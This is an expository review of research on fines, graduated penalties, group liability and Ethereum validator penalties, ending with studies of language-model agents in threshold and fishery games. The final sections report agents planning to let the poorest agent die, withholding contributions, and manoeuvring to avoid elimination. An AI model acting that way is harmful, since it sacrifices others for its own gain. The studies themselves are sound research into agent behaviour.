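- Members who had been fined may have taken revenge in the next period. They had to guess at a target, because the experiment hid what each person had contributed earlier.

Such fines weaken the incentive to contribute, which depends on how much more free-riders lose to fines than contributors do. In the token game, a free-rider gains 12 tokens. If free-riders lose an average of 15 to fines and full contributors lose 1, contributing is better by 2. If contributors lose 4 and free-riders still lose 15, free-riding is better by 1.

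Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) compared punishment across societies. Teo (2026), who had language-model agents play the same game in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, reports that it was the basic game Fehr and Gächter used with fixed groups. Alsobay and colleagues cite the comparison among studies that found that how well punishment works varies widely between populations, and among studies in which the costs of punishment could outweigh its benefits. The Zurich students' restraint towards high contributors is therefore a poor guide to what other groups will do.

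Members may target fines better when they discuss them first. Tabero (2023), in *Deliberation, Democracy, and Mechanisms for Cooperation*, compared individual players with small teams that made each decision together. When they could fine others, teams directed their fines at low contributors and outperformed individuals, which Tabero attributes to the deliberation within teams.

### Requiring members to agree

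Requiring other members to agree to a fine can stop one member from fining a contributor out of spite. Van Miltenburg and colleagues tested this in a public goods game, varying whether a punishment needed the support of one member, a majority or the whole group. Contributions were highest when one member could act alone, lower under majority rule and lowest under unanimity. The researchers point out that consensus is hard to reach, and that free-riders go unpunished when a group can't agree.

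Joint punishment worked better than individual punishment in a different game, although it did not make the group richer. In *Coordinated and uncoordinated punishment in a team investment game* (Calabuig, Jiménez-Jiménez and colleagues, 2024), 270 students played in fixed groups of three for 15 rounds. Each group had two investors and one allocator, and each player had 20 units of experimental money per round. If both investors paid 5, their project yielded 30, and the allocator decided how much of this to split equally between them. Each investor could then pay 5 to punish the allocator.

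In one version, each investor could punish the allocator independently. One punisher took 30 percent of the allocator's earnings, and two took 60 percent. In two other versions, punishment had no effect unless both investors paid for it, and then it took 60 or 80 percent, depending on the version. In a fourth version, punishment was impossible.

When punishment required both investors, they invested together more often and the allocator returned more than when each could punish alone. One reason is that an investor who could punish alone tended to leave punishing to the other. But total earnings were no higher, because investors also punished together more often. Groups earned most when nobody could punish. Even the 80 percent version only matched the investment and returns of groups without punishment, so coordination helped only compared with individual punishment, which had made matters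 worse.

The payoffs show why the gains disappeared. A joint investment raises the three players' total from 60 to 80. Joint punishment then costs the investors 10 and takes at least 12 from the allocator, who always has 20 or more. However much the allocator returned, punishment therefore destroys at least 22, more than the 20 the investment created. It can benefit the group only by improving later rounds. Later gains also have to make up for the losses from fines in a public goods game, although this game differs in that one player controls the whole return and can't punish back.

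### How long the gains take

In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, groups with fines had early losses because members contributed less at the start than they did later, and these low contributions provoked more fines. Their earnings improved as contributions rose and fines became rarer, while earnings in groups without fines kept falling. By the fourth period, groups with fines and fixed membership were earning more than groups without fines. Groups whose members changed took until the ninth period, which was too late to make up for their early losses.

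The threat of fines costs a group little when members rarely have to carry it out. A group reaches that point faster if its members stay together and can see that earlier fines had an effect. In a project with only a few rounds, or one whose members change constantly, fines may raise contributions throughout without the gains ever covering the cost of the fines.

### Which features decide whether fines help

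Most experiments change one or two features of the game and keep the rest constant, so it is hard to know how widely their results apply. Alsobay and colleagues varied 14 features at once. Groups had 2 to 20 members and played 1 to 30 rounds, with marginal returns from 0.06 to 0.7. Other features included the price and strength of a fine, whether members could chat, and whether they could also pay to reward one another. The experiment took place online with 7,100 people, and the researchers ran every setting both with and without fines.

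Alsobay and colleagues covered many settings in the first wave but ran each only once. In a second wave, they chose 20 new settings at random and ran each 8 to 12 times with fines and without. Fines again raised contributions, from 74 to 82 percent of the endowment, but lowered normalized efficiency from 0.72 to 0.68. This fall was smaller than in the first wave and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Efficiency fell from 0.72 to 0.40 in the worst setting and rose from 0.63 to 0.81 in the best.

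Those extremes probably exaggerate the true range. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that real differences between settings explain only about a third of the variation in the effect of fines, and that chance explains the rest. Chance probably exaggerated the effect most in the settings where the measured effect was largest.

Fines could not raise contributions as much here as in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, because contributions were already high without them. Alsobay and colleagues' participants contributed 73 or 74 percent of their endowment without fines, compared with 19 percent in Fehr and Gächter's changing groups and 38 percent in their fixed ones. Fines could therefore add at most about another quarter of the endowment, but the group still lost tokens whenever someone imposed one.

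Alsobay and colleagues fitted a statistical model to data from the first wave and used it to predict the earnings of groups with fines in the second. To find out which features mattered, they scrambled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. A large increase in error means the model relied heavily on that feature.

| Feature | Increase in error | Effect on groups that could fine |
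|---|---|---|
| Members can chat | 60% | Higher earnings |
| Tokens start in the shared fund instead of with members | 18% | Higher earnings if members can contribute any amount, lower if they must give all or nothing |
| Number of rounds | 11.5% | Longer games help only if members can chat |
| Members can also pay for rewards | 4.6% | Higher earnings |
| Damage done by a fine for each coin spent | Close to zero | Little or none |

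Chatting may help because members can agree on how much everyone should contribute and whom to fine, which would prevent misdirected fines and keep several members from fining the same offender. Communication mattered more than any other feature in the experiment, but the results don't identify the mechanism. Seeing other members' earnings reduced the benefit of longer games. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that members may become discouraged when they see free-riders, or contributors who never punish, earning more than they do.

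The last row of the table is surprising because, in theory, a fine works only if it takes more than the offender gained. Alsobay and colleagues consider two explanations. The setting in which members impose fines may really matter more than the strength of each fine, or the model may have fit chance patterns in the first wave of games that didn't recur in the second. Members can also make up for a weak fine by buying more of it, so the damage per coin doesn't determine the total penalty.

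The model explained 53 percent of the variation in the earnings of the new groups. Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to make the same predictions. The academics' average forecast explained 2 percent and the public's 5 percent, so both were hardly better than guessing the same average for every setting. None of the 553 people predicted better than the model. The size of the model's advantage is uncertain because there were only 20 settings to predict, and the 95 percent confidence interval for its advantage over the academics just includes zero.

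The average effect of fines is therefore a poor predictor of how they would work in a particular group. The model is also a limited guide, because it explained only about half of the variation and the researchers didn't test its predictions in other populations.

### Official fines or fines by members

Groups can also replace fines by members with an official scheme. In *State or Nature?* (Kamei, Putterman and Tyran, 2014), groups voted on which of the two to use and designed the official scheme themselves. Official schemes were popular and efficient when they had no up-front cost.

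That condition matters because an official scheme may cost money even if everyone obeys. In the token game, a scheme that costs each member 5 tokens per round uses up nearly half of the 12 tokens each gains from full cooperation. Fines by members cost nothing once everyone contributes, but reaching that point depends on members who are willing to pay to punish others. A free official scheme avoids both the fixed charge and the need for members to pay for punishment.

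Members who choose an official scheme may not make it strict enough. Tabero also let players choose between the two systems and found that teams voted for higher official fines than individuals did. In the token game, a fine that is certain to be imposed deters a selfish member only if it exceeds 0.6 tokens per token withheld, so a small difference in the rate can determine whether the scheme works.

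### Penalties that escalate

Participants in Fehr and Gächter's experiment imposed larger fines on members who contributed less, though no rule required it. Each token a member contributed below the others' average added about 0.42 punishment points in fixed groups and about 0.24 in changing groups. Participants couldn't punish repeat offenders more heavily, because the screen listed the other members in a random order every period and nobody could tell who had free-ridden before. The experiment shows that people choose graded penalties, but it had no version with a flat fine, so it doesn't show whether graded penalties sustain more cooperation than flat ones.

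Anderson, DeAngelo and colleagues (2015), in *Penalty Structures and Deterrance in a Two-Stage Model*, tested fines for repeat offences. Penal codes commonly punish a second offence more heavily than the first, but economic models of law enforcement generally support flat or falling fines. In the laboratory, falling fines reduced risky behaviour more than rising ones did.

The token game shows how that can happen. Suppose a member has two chances to gain 12 tokens by free-riding, and the group detects half of all violations. The fines for a first and a second detected violation total 45 tokens.

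| First fine | Second fine | Average gain from a first violation | What a selfish member does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 9.5 | Free-rides until caught |
| 22.5 | 22.5 | 0.75 | Free-rides both times |
| 40 | 5 | −8 | Contributes both times |

Under the falling fines, a member who has been caught once faces a smaller fine and could then gain 9.5 on average by free-riding. But the chance of being caught that first time is only one in two, so the expected gain at the outset is 4.75, which doesn't make up for the expected loss of 8. A heavy second fine does little to prevent a first violation, because many offenders never face it.

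Participants took future penalties into account as well as current ones. Past convictions also deterred them, even though a conviction didn't change the chance of detection. This effect could help a graduated rule, since even a light first penalty may discourage another offence, but it wasn't strong enough to make rising fines the better deterrent.

The result doesn't apply directly to shared projects. Anderson and colleagues studied individual offending, not a contribution game, so there were no fellow members who might stop contributing when they saw a free-rider receive only a light fine. Falling fines also lose the main advantage of graduated penalties, which is that mistakes cost honest members little. In the example, if the group wrongly accuses a contributor once, that contributor loses 40 tokens under falling fines and 5 under rising ones.

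Solda and Villeval's exclusion experiment is closer to a shared project but doesn't isolate the effect of escalation. When the length of exclusion was fixed, it didn't depend on a member's record. When groups chose the length, they gave longer exclusions to members who might have behaved worse anyway.

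## Consequence rules in working institutions

Farmers, borrowers and investors can lose water, credit or savings under the rules of the groups they belong to, and some of those rules have lasted for generations. Observing these groups shows how people respond to larger and longer-lasting losses than laboratory experiments impose. But groups usually choose their own rules, which makes it hard to tell what the rules caused. Groups that collapsed also leave fewer records than survivors, which can make the survivors' rules look more effective than they were.

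### Graduated penalties in shared forests and fisheries

Ostrom drew on many case studies of communities that managed their own forests, fisheries and irrigation systems. The rules of the communities that had lasted shared general features, though no specific rule was common to all of them. *Governing the Commons* (1990) condenses these features into eight design principles. Under the fifth, members who break a rule are likely to receive a penalty that depends on "the seriousness and context of the offense", imposed by other members or by officials who answer to them.

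Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested the design principles on 77 cases from later studies. For each case, they recorded whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term and which principles it met. Only 36 cases had clear information about both graduated penalties and success.

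| Graduated penalties | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 13 | 7 |
| Absent | 4 | 12 |

Of the communities with graduated penalties, 65 percent succeeded, compared with 25 percent of those without. If penalties and success were unrelated, a link at least this strong would appear in about 2 percent of such samples. Cox and colleagues call this moderate support. Success was much more strongly linked to another principle, that the people who monitor compliance should belong to the community or answer to it. Of the 28 communities that met this principle, 27 succeeded, compared with 2 of the 10 that did not meet it.

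One study in the review, by Ghate and Nagendra (2005), compared three forest communities in Maharashtra, India. All three had graduated penalties on paper, but only one applied them strictly, and only that one managed its forest well.

The review can't separate the effect of escalation from the effect of enforcement either. A community without graduated penalties might have had flat penalties, penalties imposed by outsiders or none. The gap between 65 and 25 percent may therefore show only that having some penalty that members expect to face helps. The laboratory experiments don't settle this, because the one that compared rising fines with flat and falling ones didn't involve a shared project.

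A community's success or failure can also influence which penalties it uses. Agrawal and Chhatre (2006), discussed in the review, studied 95 community-managed forests in India and found that forests with guards were in worse condition. They concluded that villages hire guards and impose fines more often when a forest is already in poor condition. This would make penalties look less effective than they are. The opposite bias is also possible, because a community that already cooperates well can more easily agree on penalties and enforce them.

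Close social ties might explain both good penalties and good results, or make penalties unnecessary. Cleaver (2000) found that villagers in Zimbabwe's Nkayi District preferred negotiating a consensus to imposing sanctions. The village that seemed most successful at managing its water also stood out for its other cooperative activities.

Cox and colleagues couldn't adjust for such differences because most cases lacked information on several principles, so they had to test each principle separately. They also relied on the original researchers' judgements. About two thirds of the studies explicitly evaluated Ostrom's principles, and researchers who knew the theory might have looked harder for graduated penalties in successful communities. Overall, though, these studies were no more favourable to the principles than the rest.

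### Group liability in microcredit

In group lending, borrowers are liable for one another's debts. If one member defaults and the others don't cover the debt, the whole group loses access to further loans. The bank can see who has paid, so unlike the manager in Holmström's model, it could penalize the defaulter alone. The argument for group liability depends on what neighbours know about each other. Karlan and Giné write in *Peer Monitoring and Enforcement* that the rule is supposed to give borrowers a reason to choose reliable partners, monitor them and press them to repay. But it may also create so much pressure that good clients stop borrowing.

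In theory, group liability can either raise or lower repayment. Suppose five borrowers owe 100 each, and each values access to future loans at 150. Under individual liability, everyone who can pay does so. Under group liability, the result depends on how many can't pay:

- **One can't pay.** The other four can save the group by paying 125 each, which is less than the 150 they would lose. The bank collects 500 instead of the 400 it would get under individual liability.
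- **Two can't pay.** The other three would have to pay about 167 each, so they do better to default as well. The bank collects nothing instead of 300.

Giné and Karlan (2014), in *Group versus individual liability*, tested group liability in two randomized trials in the Philippines. In the first, a bank removed group liability from randomly selected existing groups. In the second, villages new to the programme were randomly assigned group or individual liability. All groups continued to hold weekly meetings.

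The two trials test different parts of the argument. Members of existing groups had already screened one another under group liability, so the first trial shows whether they still needed the threat to monitor each other and repay. In the second trial, borrowers under individual liability never had a financial reason to choose their partners carefully.

Giné and Karlan found no increase in default in existing groups that switched to individual liability, either at first or after three years, and no change in default in the new areas. The groups that switched were also larger after three years. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs field experiments on poverty, individual liability attracted more new clients and made existing lending centres 13.7 percentage points (37 percent) less likely to dissolve. This implies that about 37 percent of centres dissolved under group liability and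 about 23 percent under individual liability.

In new areas, the bank's loan officers were less willing to open groups with individual liability, even though defaults hadn't risen, and this slowed the programme's growth. The officers may have expected more defaults, or more work collecting debts themselves.

Because the rules were assigned at random, this is much stronger evidence than the association between graduated penalties and success. It shows that these borrowers didn't need a threat against the whole group to repay. But the weekly meetings continued and may have kept up some social pressure, so we can't tell whether they would have repaid without any contact with one another. Repaying a loan also differs from contributing to a shared project. Under individual liability, one borrower's default costs the others nothing, so they have less reason to stop paying when someone else does.

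### Ethereum's penalties for validators

Ethereum is a network that keeps a shared record of transactions in its currency, ether (ETH). Its validators are programs that check new blocks of transactions and vote on them. To run one, an operator deposits a stake of at least 32 ETH. Blocks become final when validators with two thirds of the total stake vote for them, so finality works like a threshold game. Validators vote once per epoch (6.4 minutes).

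The network's software applies the penalties automatically and destroys the ether it takes, so no other validator receives it. The values below include the changes in *Electra*, Ethereum's specification for an upgrade that took effect in May 2025. Another major upgrade, Glamsterdam, had no main-network launch date in late November 2026, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026).

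Each vote by an Ethereum validator has three parts. According to Ethereum's guide *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, a validator that misses either of two of these parts loses as much as it would have earned for that part. Missing the third part or failing to propose a block only forfeits the reward. By the guide's weights, the penalty for an hour offline equals about 44 minutes of voting rewards. A validator with a 32 ETH stake would lose about 0.002 ETH per day offline if the network has 500,000 validators, and less if it has more.

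**The inactivity leak.** If the network goes more than four epochs without finalising, it starts to charge absent validators much more. eth2book's *Inactivity leak*, a chapter of Benjamin Edgington's online book on Ethereum, describes how the penalty grows. During a leak, each validator has a score that rises by 4 for every missed vote and falls by 1 for every correct and timely one, but never below zero. The penalty in each epoch is proportional to the score, so a validator that stays offline loses more in every epoch than in the one before. Its stake after t epochs is approximately

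B(t) = B₀ × e^(−t²/(2 × 2²⁴))

where B₀ is its stake at the start. The constant 2²⁴ comes from an earlier upgrade, Ethereum's *Bellatrix*.

Suppose validators with 40 percent of the stake go offline and don't return. The remaining 60 percent can't finalise anything, because that takes two thirds of the stake. Once the absent validators' stake has shrunk by a quarter, from 40 to 30, the other 60 make up two thirds of the new total of 90. By the formula, this takes about 3,100 epochs, or two weeks. An absent validator that started with 32 ETH would have lost about 0.05 ETH after one day, 2.3 ETH after a week and 8 ETH by the time the network recovered.

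Penalizing absent validators helps Ethereum reach its threshold because the threshold is a share of the remaining stake. In Chen's threshold game, the threshold is fixed, so eliminating a member who still has resources makes it harder to reach. Ethereum's penalties can also make a network split permanent. If a broken connection divides the network in two, each side treats the other's validators as absent and drains their stake. After a few weeks, the two sides may finalize different records and never reunite. The designers accepted this risk for any fault that can't be fixed within that time.

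Validators that keep voting during a leak don't lose any stake, but they earn nothing for their votes. This rule is meant to stop an attacker from knocking other validators offline and collecting rewards while the others' stakes shrink. The scoring system also protects validators with an unreliable connection. A validator that votes in a share p of epochs can expect its score to change by 4(1 − p) − p, or 4 − 5p, per epoch, so its score stays close to zero if it votes at least 80 percent of the time. Under an older version without individual scores, a validator that performed 90 percent of its duties could lose 4 percent of its stake in a leak where a fully absent validator lost 40 percent.

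**Slashing.** The network reserves its most severe penalties for validators that contradict themselves, for example by voting for two competing blocks or proposing two blocks for the same slot. The offender loses 1/4,096 of its stake at once, or about 0.008 ETH out of 32. It must also leave the network, and its remaining stake stays locked for about 36 days, during which it pays the penalties for missed votes. Halfway through, it pays a correlation penalty, which eth2book's *Slashing* gives as

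min(B, 3SB/T)

where B is the offender's stake, S is the total stake of all validators slashed in the 18 days before and after its own slashing, and T is the total stake in the network. The table shows the result for a validator with 32 ETH when the total stake is 32 million ETH.

| Share of total stake slashed | Correlation penalty | Total with the initial penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One validator in a million | 0.0001 ETH | 0.008 ETH |
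| 1% | 0.96 ETH | 0.97 ETH |
| 10% | 9.6 ETH | 9.6 ETH |
| One third or more | Entire stake | Entire stake |

Before Electra, the initial penalty was 1/32 of the stake, so an isolated offender with 32 ETH lost 1 ETH. Electra cut the penalty by a factor of 128 and raised the maximum stake per validator from 32 to 2,048 ETH. A validator with the maximum stake now loses 0.5 ETH for a single mistake, instead of the 64 ETH it would have lost at the old rate. The correlation penalty used to be rounded down to whole ether, so it was zero for small incidents. It now applies to every slashed validator, but it is negligible for an isolated offender.

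A validator is forced to exit if it is slashed or if its stake falls too low. A 32 ETH validator that is offline throughout a leak reaches that point after 4,686 epochs, or almost three weeks, when it has less than 16.75 ETH left. In both cases the operator can eventually withdraw whatever remains, whereas an eliminated agent in Chen's game forfeits everything.

### Which of Ethereum's penalties have been used

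Validators pay the small penalties whenever they miss votes, but the heavier ones have rarely been applied on the main network. The first inactivity leak there occurred on 12 May 2023, when finality was delayed for nine epochs, or just under an hour. By the formula, even a validator offline throughout would have lost well under 0.001 ETH to the leak. An earlier leak on a test network lasted until the validators could finalise again, but no real money was at stake.

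Slashing has cost operators more. Rated, which tracks validator performance, puts the typical loss at 0.25 ETH when the current system began, rising to 0.5 and then 1 ETH after later upgrades, and falling to about 0.008 ETH since Electra. Nearly all of these cases seem to have been accidents. According to eth2book, operators had run the same validator on two machines, perhaps to keep it online if one failed, and the two copies contradicted each other. The one known exception was a deliberate attack on a service that handles blocks for validators. Edgington considered the old 1 ETH penalty too harsh because it mostly fell on small operators who had made configuration mistakes.

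While Ethereum was phasing in the correlation penalty, no slashing incident was large enough to raise that penalty above zero. It is therefore unclear whether the threat of losing an entire stake has prevented attacks, or whether few people would have attempted one anyway. The 2025 cut to the initial penalty isn't a clean test of that penalty's effect either, because it applied to all validators at once and left no comparison group.

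### How the three institutions differ

| Choice | Communities with graduated penalties | Group-liability lending | Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A member's own violation | A debt that the group leaves unpaid | A validator's own missed or contradictory votes; penalties for absence grow if the network can't finalise |
| Who bears the loss | The violator | Every member, including those who repaid | Validators at fault; during a leak, the others lose their voting rewards |
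| How heavy it is | Light at first; grows with the gravity or number of violations | Loss of access to credit | Tiny for isolated faults; can grow to the entire stake |
| Who decides and pays | Members, or officials who answer to them | The bank sets the rule; members monitor one another | Software decides; validators earn a reward for reporting slashable offences |

Group lending is the only one of the three that imposes its main penalty on members who did their part, and the trials suggest that this wasn't necessary for repayment. Ethereum also reacts to the group's failure, but mainly by raising the penalty for those who caused it. That requires a reliable record of what each validator did, which the network gets from the votes. To get such a record, a village has to hire guards or have its members patrol. In one Nepalese forest that Cox and colleagues describe, households paid and supervised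 the guards. In another, the local authorities paid them, residents didn't supervise them, and overuse was becoming a problem by the end of the study.

The three also differ in how they reward enforcement. A validator that includes proof of a slashable offence in a block earns 1/4,096 of the offender's stake. This avoids second-order free-riding by making reporting profitable. Operators still can't profit from reporting their own validators, because the reward only equals the initial penalty and they would also pay the other penalties. Under group liability, members monitor one another to protect their own access to credit, while individual liability leaves more of the monitoring to the bank.

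Institutions can react in opposite ways when many members are in trouble at once. In a drought, some irrigation communities in Peru and New Mexico relax their usual water-sharing rules so that every household gets enough to live on. Ethereum instead raises the penalty when many validators contradict themselves at the same time, because this could be a coordinated attack. A bug in widely used software could also cause this, and the higher penalty would then fall on operators who had done nothing wrong except choose a popular program. That risk gives operators a reason to use different programs.

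## Language-model agents when only the consequence rule changes

Researchers can put the same language-model agents in the same position thousands of times and change only the rule, which they can't do with a real village. Chen did this in July 2026 with the threshold game and its five group-triggered rules.

### The same agents under five rules

The three agents start each game with 12 units of wealth between them. Chen used all 19 ways of dividing this wealth in whole units and paired each with 12 thresholds, which makes 228 settings. The divisions range from 4 units each to 12 for one agent and nothing for the other two. In 7 of the 19, at least one agent starts with nothing and so can't contribute.

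In each game, all three agents ran on the same model. Chen tested seven models: gemini-3-pro and gemini-2.5-flash-lite from Google, gpt-5.1, gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-4.1-nano from OpenAI, and claude-3.5-haiku and claude-haiku-4.5 from Anthropic. The most capable were gemini-3-pro and gpt-5.1, and the other five were smaller and cheaper.

Each population played every setting at least four times under each rule, for 33,924 games in total. Every agent was prompted to survive and become the richest. Agents could see who had left the game but couldn't talk to one another. They wrote down their reasoning, which Chen sorted automatically by type.

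### Fatality under each rule

Changing the rule moved average fatality by 22 to 58 percentage points in every population. The table shows how gemini-3-pro did under each rule, and the lowest and highest fatality among the seven populations.

| Rule | gemini-3-pro | Lowest of the seven | Highest of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 41% | 0% (five populations) | 41% (gemini-3-pro) |
| Random elimination | 16% | 9% | 40% |
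| Vote-based elimination | 18% | 8% (gpt-4.1-nano) | 76% (gpt-5.1) |
| Poorest-eliminated | 48% | 15% | 71% (gpt-5.1) |
| Richest-eliminated | 9% | 9% (gemini-3-pro) | 58% |

All-or-nothing was the safest rule on average for six populations. Groups in five of them almost never failed under it, while the sixth, gpt-5.1, had a fatality of 23 percent. The richest-eliminated rule was safest for gemini-3-pro but most dangerous for the two Claude and two GPT-4.1 populations, whose fatality under it ranged from 22 to 58 percent. A designer who chose the safest rule for one model and then switched to another could end up with the most dangerous rule.

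Under all-or-nothing, a group loses either everyone or no one, so gemini-3-pro's 41 percent means about two groups in five were wiped out. Under the poorest-eliminated rule, a group of three that loses only its poorest member has a fatality rate of 33 percent. Gpt-5.1's rate was 71 percent, so its groups lost more than two members on average, and eliminating the poorest rarely saved the rest.

The averages mix easy and hard settings. When the threshold was low, groups often succeeded under every rule. Fatality for gpt-5.1 rose under all five rules once the threshold passed about half of the group's wealth. Under all-or-nothing, gemini-3-pro failed mostly at intermediate thresholds and did better when the fund needed all 12 units. With that threshold, every agent has to give everything, so the others cannot make up for what one agent keeps.

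Chen stresses that the poorest-eliminated rule was not decisively the safest in any of the 228 settings for any population. For five populations, this is weak evidence about that rule, because their groups almost never failed under all-or-nothing and no other rule could do much better. For gpt-5.1, only all-or-nothing and richest-eliminated were ever decisively safest, so voting and random elimination had the same result as the poorest-eliminated rule. The finding sets the poorest-eliminated rule apart only for gemini-3-pro, where each of the other four rules was decisively safest in some settings.

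More direct evidence against the rule is that it eliminated the poorest agent in 30 to 87 percent of games, depending on the population, even though every group started with enough wealth to save all its members.

### How groups failed

The agents' written reasoning helps explain these results, although the reasons a model gives may not be what caused its choice. Most of the predicted failures appeared in only some populations.

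**All-or-nothing.** Groups failed in the way Chen predicted: agents kept their wealth because they expected others to fill the fund. Only gemini-3-pro and gpt-5.1 did this often.

Under random elimination, gpt-5.1 groups collected an average of 37 percent of the threshold in the first round. In failed games, agents claimed in 49 percent of their first-round explanations that contributing couldn't reduce their own risk of elimination. This is only partly right, because contributing can prevent the failure that triggers the draw. The rule did little harm in other populations, and it was decisively the worst rule in at most five settings for any one population.

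Under vote-based elimination, first-round contributions by gpt-5.1 groups fell to 5 percent of the threshold, and 80 percent of individual contributions were zero. One agent planned to keep its wealth and argue during the vote that the richest should carry most of the burden, though agents could not talk to one another. The first-round votes removed 224 rich agents and 175 poor ones. Further losses followed in 87 percent of failing games. Yet gpt-4.1-nano's fatality rate under the same procedure was 8 percent.

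Under the poorest-eliminated rule, the richest agents in gpt-4.1-mini groups contributed 52 percent of their wealth at high thresholds, while the poorest contributed 81 percent. Contributing a smaller share kept the richer agents out of last place. In the first round, the rule eliminated the poorest agent 265 times, the middle one 87 times and the richest 7 times.

Some agents planned this explicitly. In a game with wealth of 0, 2 and 10 and a threshold of 12, one agent decided to contribute nothing so that the agent with 0 would die, then contribute all 12 units itself in the last round and survive as the only winner. But nobody in that game had more than 10 units, so the plan could work only if the agent with 2 contributed its share before dying. Letting the poorest agent die didn't help either, because the other two still had to supply all 12 units.

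Under the richest-eliminated rule, 55 percent of the first-round explanations in gpt-4.1-mini games that failed were about not finishing the round as the richest. One agent wanted to leave another slightly ahead, "making them the richest and risking their death instead of mine". Contributions then fell just short, and the eliminated agent took an average of 3.7 units out of the game. After an elimination, the survivors could still fill the fund in only 33 percent of games, compared with 96 percent under the poorest-eliminated rule. Chen predicted this capacity destruction. In gemini-3-pro groups, the richest agent more often covered the shortfall itself, which ended the game before anyone was removed.

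### Response to the threat or a habit of contributing

Five populations almost never failed under the all-or-nothing rule. They may have understood the threat, or they may contribute regardless of the stakes. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, using the collective-risk game that Milinski and colleagues had used with people. They varied the risk, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10, that players would lose their remaining wealth after missing the target.

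They tested five models: Claude Haiku 4.5 (which Chen also used), Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20. Four of the five contributed roughly an equal share at every risk level above zero. Four also contributed when the risk was zero, where any contribution is lost. People in the original experiment were much more sensitive to the risk.

The prompt might have encouraged this, because it told players that the group "must" reach the target and hinted twice at an equal split. Making this wording neutral made no difference at zero risk, but telling each player that only its own payoff mattered reduced contributions there for most models. Even with that instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing its full share at high risk.

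Huynh and colleagues also asked the models, in separate calls, whether contributing or withholding would earn more on average. Several answered correctly and adjusted their answers as the risk changed, but kept contributing about the same amount. This is another reason to be careful with the explanations Chen's agents gave.

A habit of contributing would explain the near-perfect record of Chen's five populations under all-or-nothing. It can't be the only reason, because the same populations lost members under the other rules. Perhaps all-or-nothing doesn't disturb the habit, while a rule that singles out the richest or poorest gives agents a position to avoid. The comparison is loose because the two studies share only one model, and because Chen's prompt told agents to become the richest, which should have discouraged contributing out of habit.

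Agents that succeed in a group running on a single model may fail in a group that mixes models. When Huynh and colleagues put two models in the same group, one agent that stopped contributing in the last round often caused the group to miss the target if the others had contributed exactly their fair share. Groups that had been contributing too much could still reach it. Models also adjusted poorly to their partners. Some played with five scripted players whose contributions were fixed so that contributing could only lose money, and all of these models still contributed something.

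Populations can also change if their operators keep the agents that earn the most. Within any one group, the member that contributes least ends up with the most, so selection in a single group of six favoured the smallest contributor and lowered the group's success. In a larger population that kept forming new groups at random, agents also gained from being in groups that succeeded, and selection favoured a model that contributed exactly its share when the risk was moderate or high.

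### Naming the victim

Under the poorest-eliminated rule, agents know in advance who will be removed. To test whether this matters, Chen deleted the words that named the victim from the prompt but kept the rule the same. This made the prompts for the poorest-eliminated and richest-eliminated rules identical. Chen tested only gpt-5.1, the population with the highest fatality under the poorest-eliminated rule, in 17 settings with four games per rule and prompt version.

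Two further tests kept the victim's name in the prompt. One replaced dramatic language with neutral wording. The other replaced the goal of becoming the richest with either a cooperative goal or survival alone. In the table, the third column covers games under the poorest-eliminated rule, and the last column is fatality under that rule minus fatality under the richest-eliminated rule.

| Prompt | Rounds | Poorest agent eliminated | Difference in fatality |
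|---|---|---|---|
| Victim named | 1 | 81% | +18 points |
| Victim not named | 1 | 22% | 0 points |
| Victim named | 3 | 87% | +41 points |
| Victim not named | 3 | 65% | −5 points |
| Victim named, neutral wording | 3 | 84% | +36 points |
| Victim named, cooperative goal | 3 | 68% | +28 points |
| Victim named, survival goal | 3 | 78% | +57 points |

In one-round games, removing the name lowered the poorest agent's elimination rate from 81 to 22 percent. Average contributions rose from 29 to 129 percent of the threshold, and many groups contributed more than they needed to. Neutral wording had almost no effect. A cooperative goal reduced the harm, but eliminating the poorest agent remained much more dangerous than eliminating the richest. The instruction to become the richest therefore doesn't explain the difference between the two rules.

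Chen concludes that the targeting comes from the prominence of the victim's identity, not from the payoffs. But deleting the name also removes information about the payoffs. A rich agent that knows the poorest will be removed can safely keep its wealth. If it doesn't know whom the rule removes, it has to consider that it might be the victim, so even a purely selfish agent would have more reason to contribute. The neutral wording kept this information and had little effect, which also suggests that agents responded to information about their own risk.

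The richest-eliminated rule fits this explanation too. Over three rounds, removing the name raised fatality under that rule by 29 points. The richest agent no longer knew it was in danger, so it had less reason to fill the fund early.

Hiding which agent would be eliminated also helped much less over three rounds, when groups still eliminated the poorest agent in 65 percent of games. Chen attributes this partly to agents working out the hidden rule from the first elimination. At least one agent worked it out in 43 of the 44 games with an elimination, and 65 percent of the explanations written after an elimination mentioned the inferred target. But most eliminations of the poorest agent happened in the first round, before anyone had seen whom the rule removed. Chen's other explanation, that agents can wait when more rounds remain, must therefore account for much of the difference.

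### Victims on the ballot

In a different experiment, naming the victim had the opposite effect. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) studied groups of five agents that share a fishery for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needs seven fish per round and has to leave permanently if its catch and savings fall short. In the harshest version, the sustainable catch declines to 28 fish per round, enough for only four of the five agents. The agents can propose laws as short programs and pass them by majority vote. Before the vote, software previews what each law would do.

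Agents often proposed removing a member but rarely agreed to it. Laws whose preview listed someone for removal made up 17 percent of all proposals, and 1.6 percent of those laws passed. In the harshest version, 91 of the 118 such laws would have removed at least two members at once, often including the agent that proposed the law. Only 2.5 percent of groups in that version reached the end without anyone starving.

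To isolate the effect of the preview, Rehm took one law from an earlier game and varied when its removal took effect. Agents on eight models, again including Claude Haiku 4.5, voted on it. They approved the law 8 percent of the time when it removed a named agent immediately, and 55 percent of the time when the removal came later and the preview showed no victim. Most voters understood what they were approving, since two thirds of the explanations for votes on the delayed law mentioned the removal.

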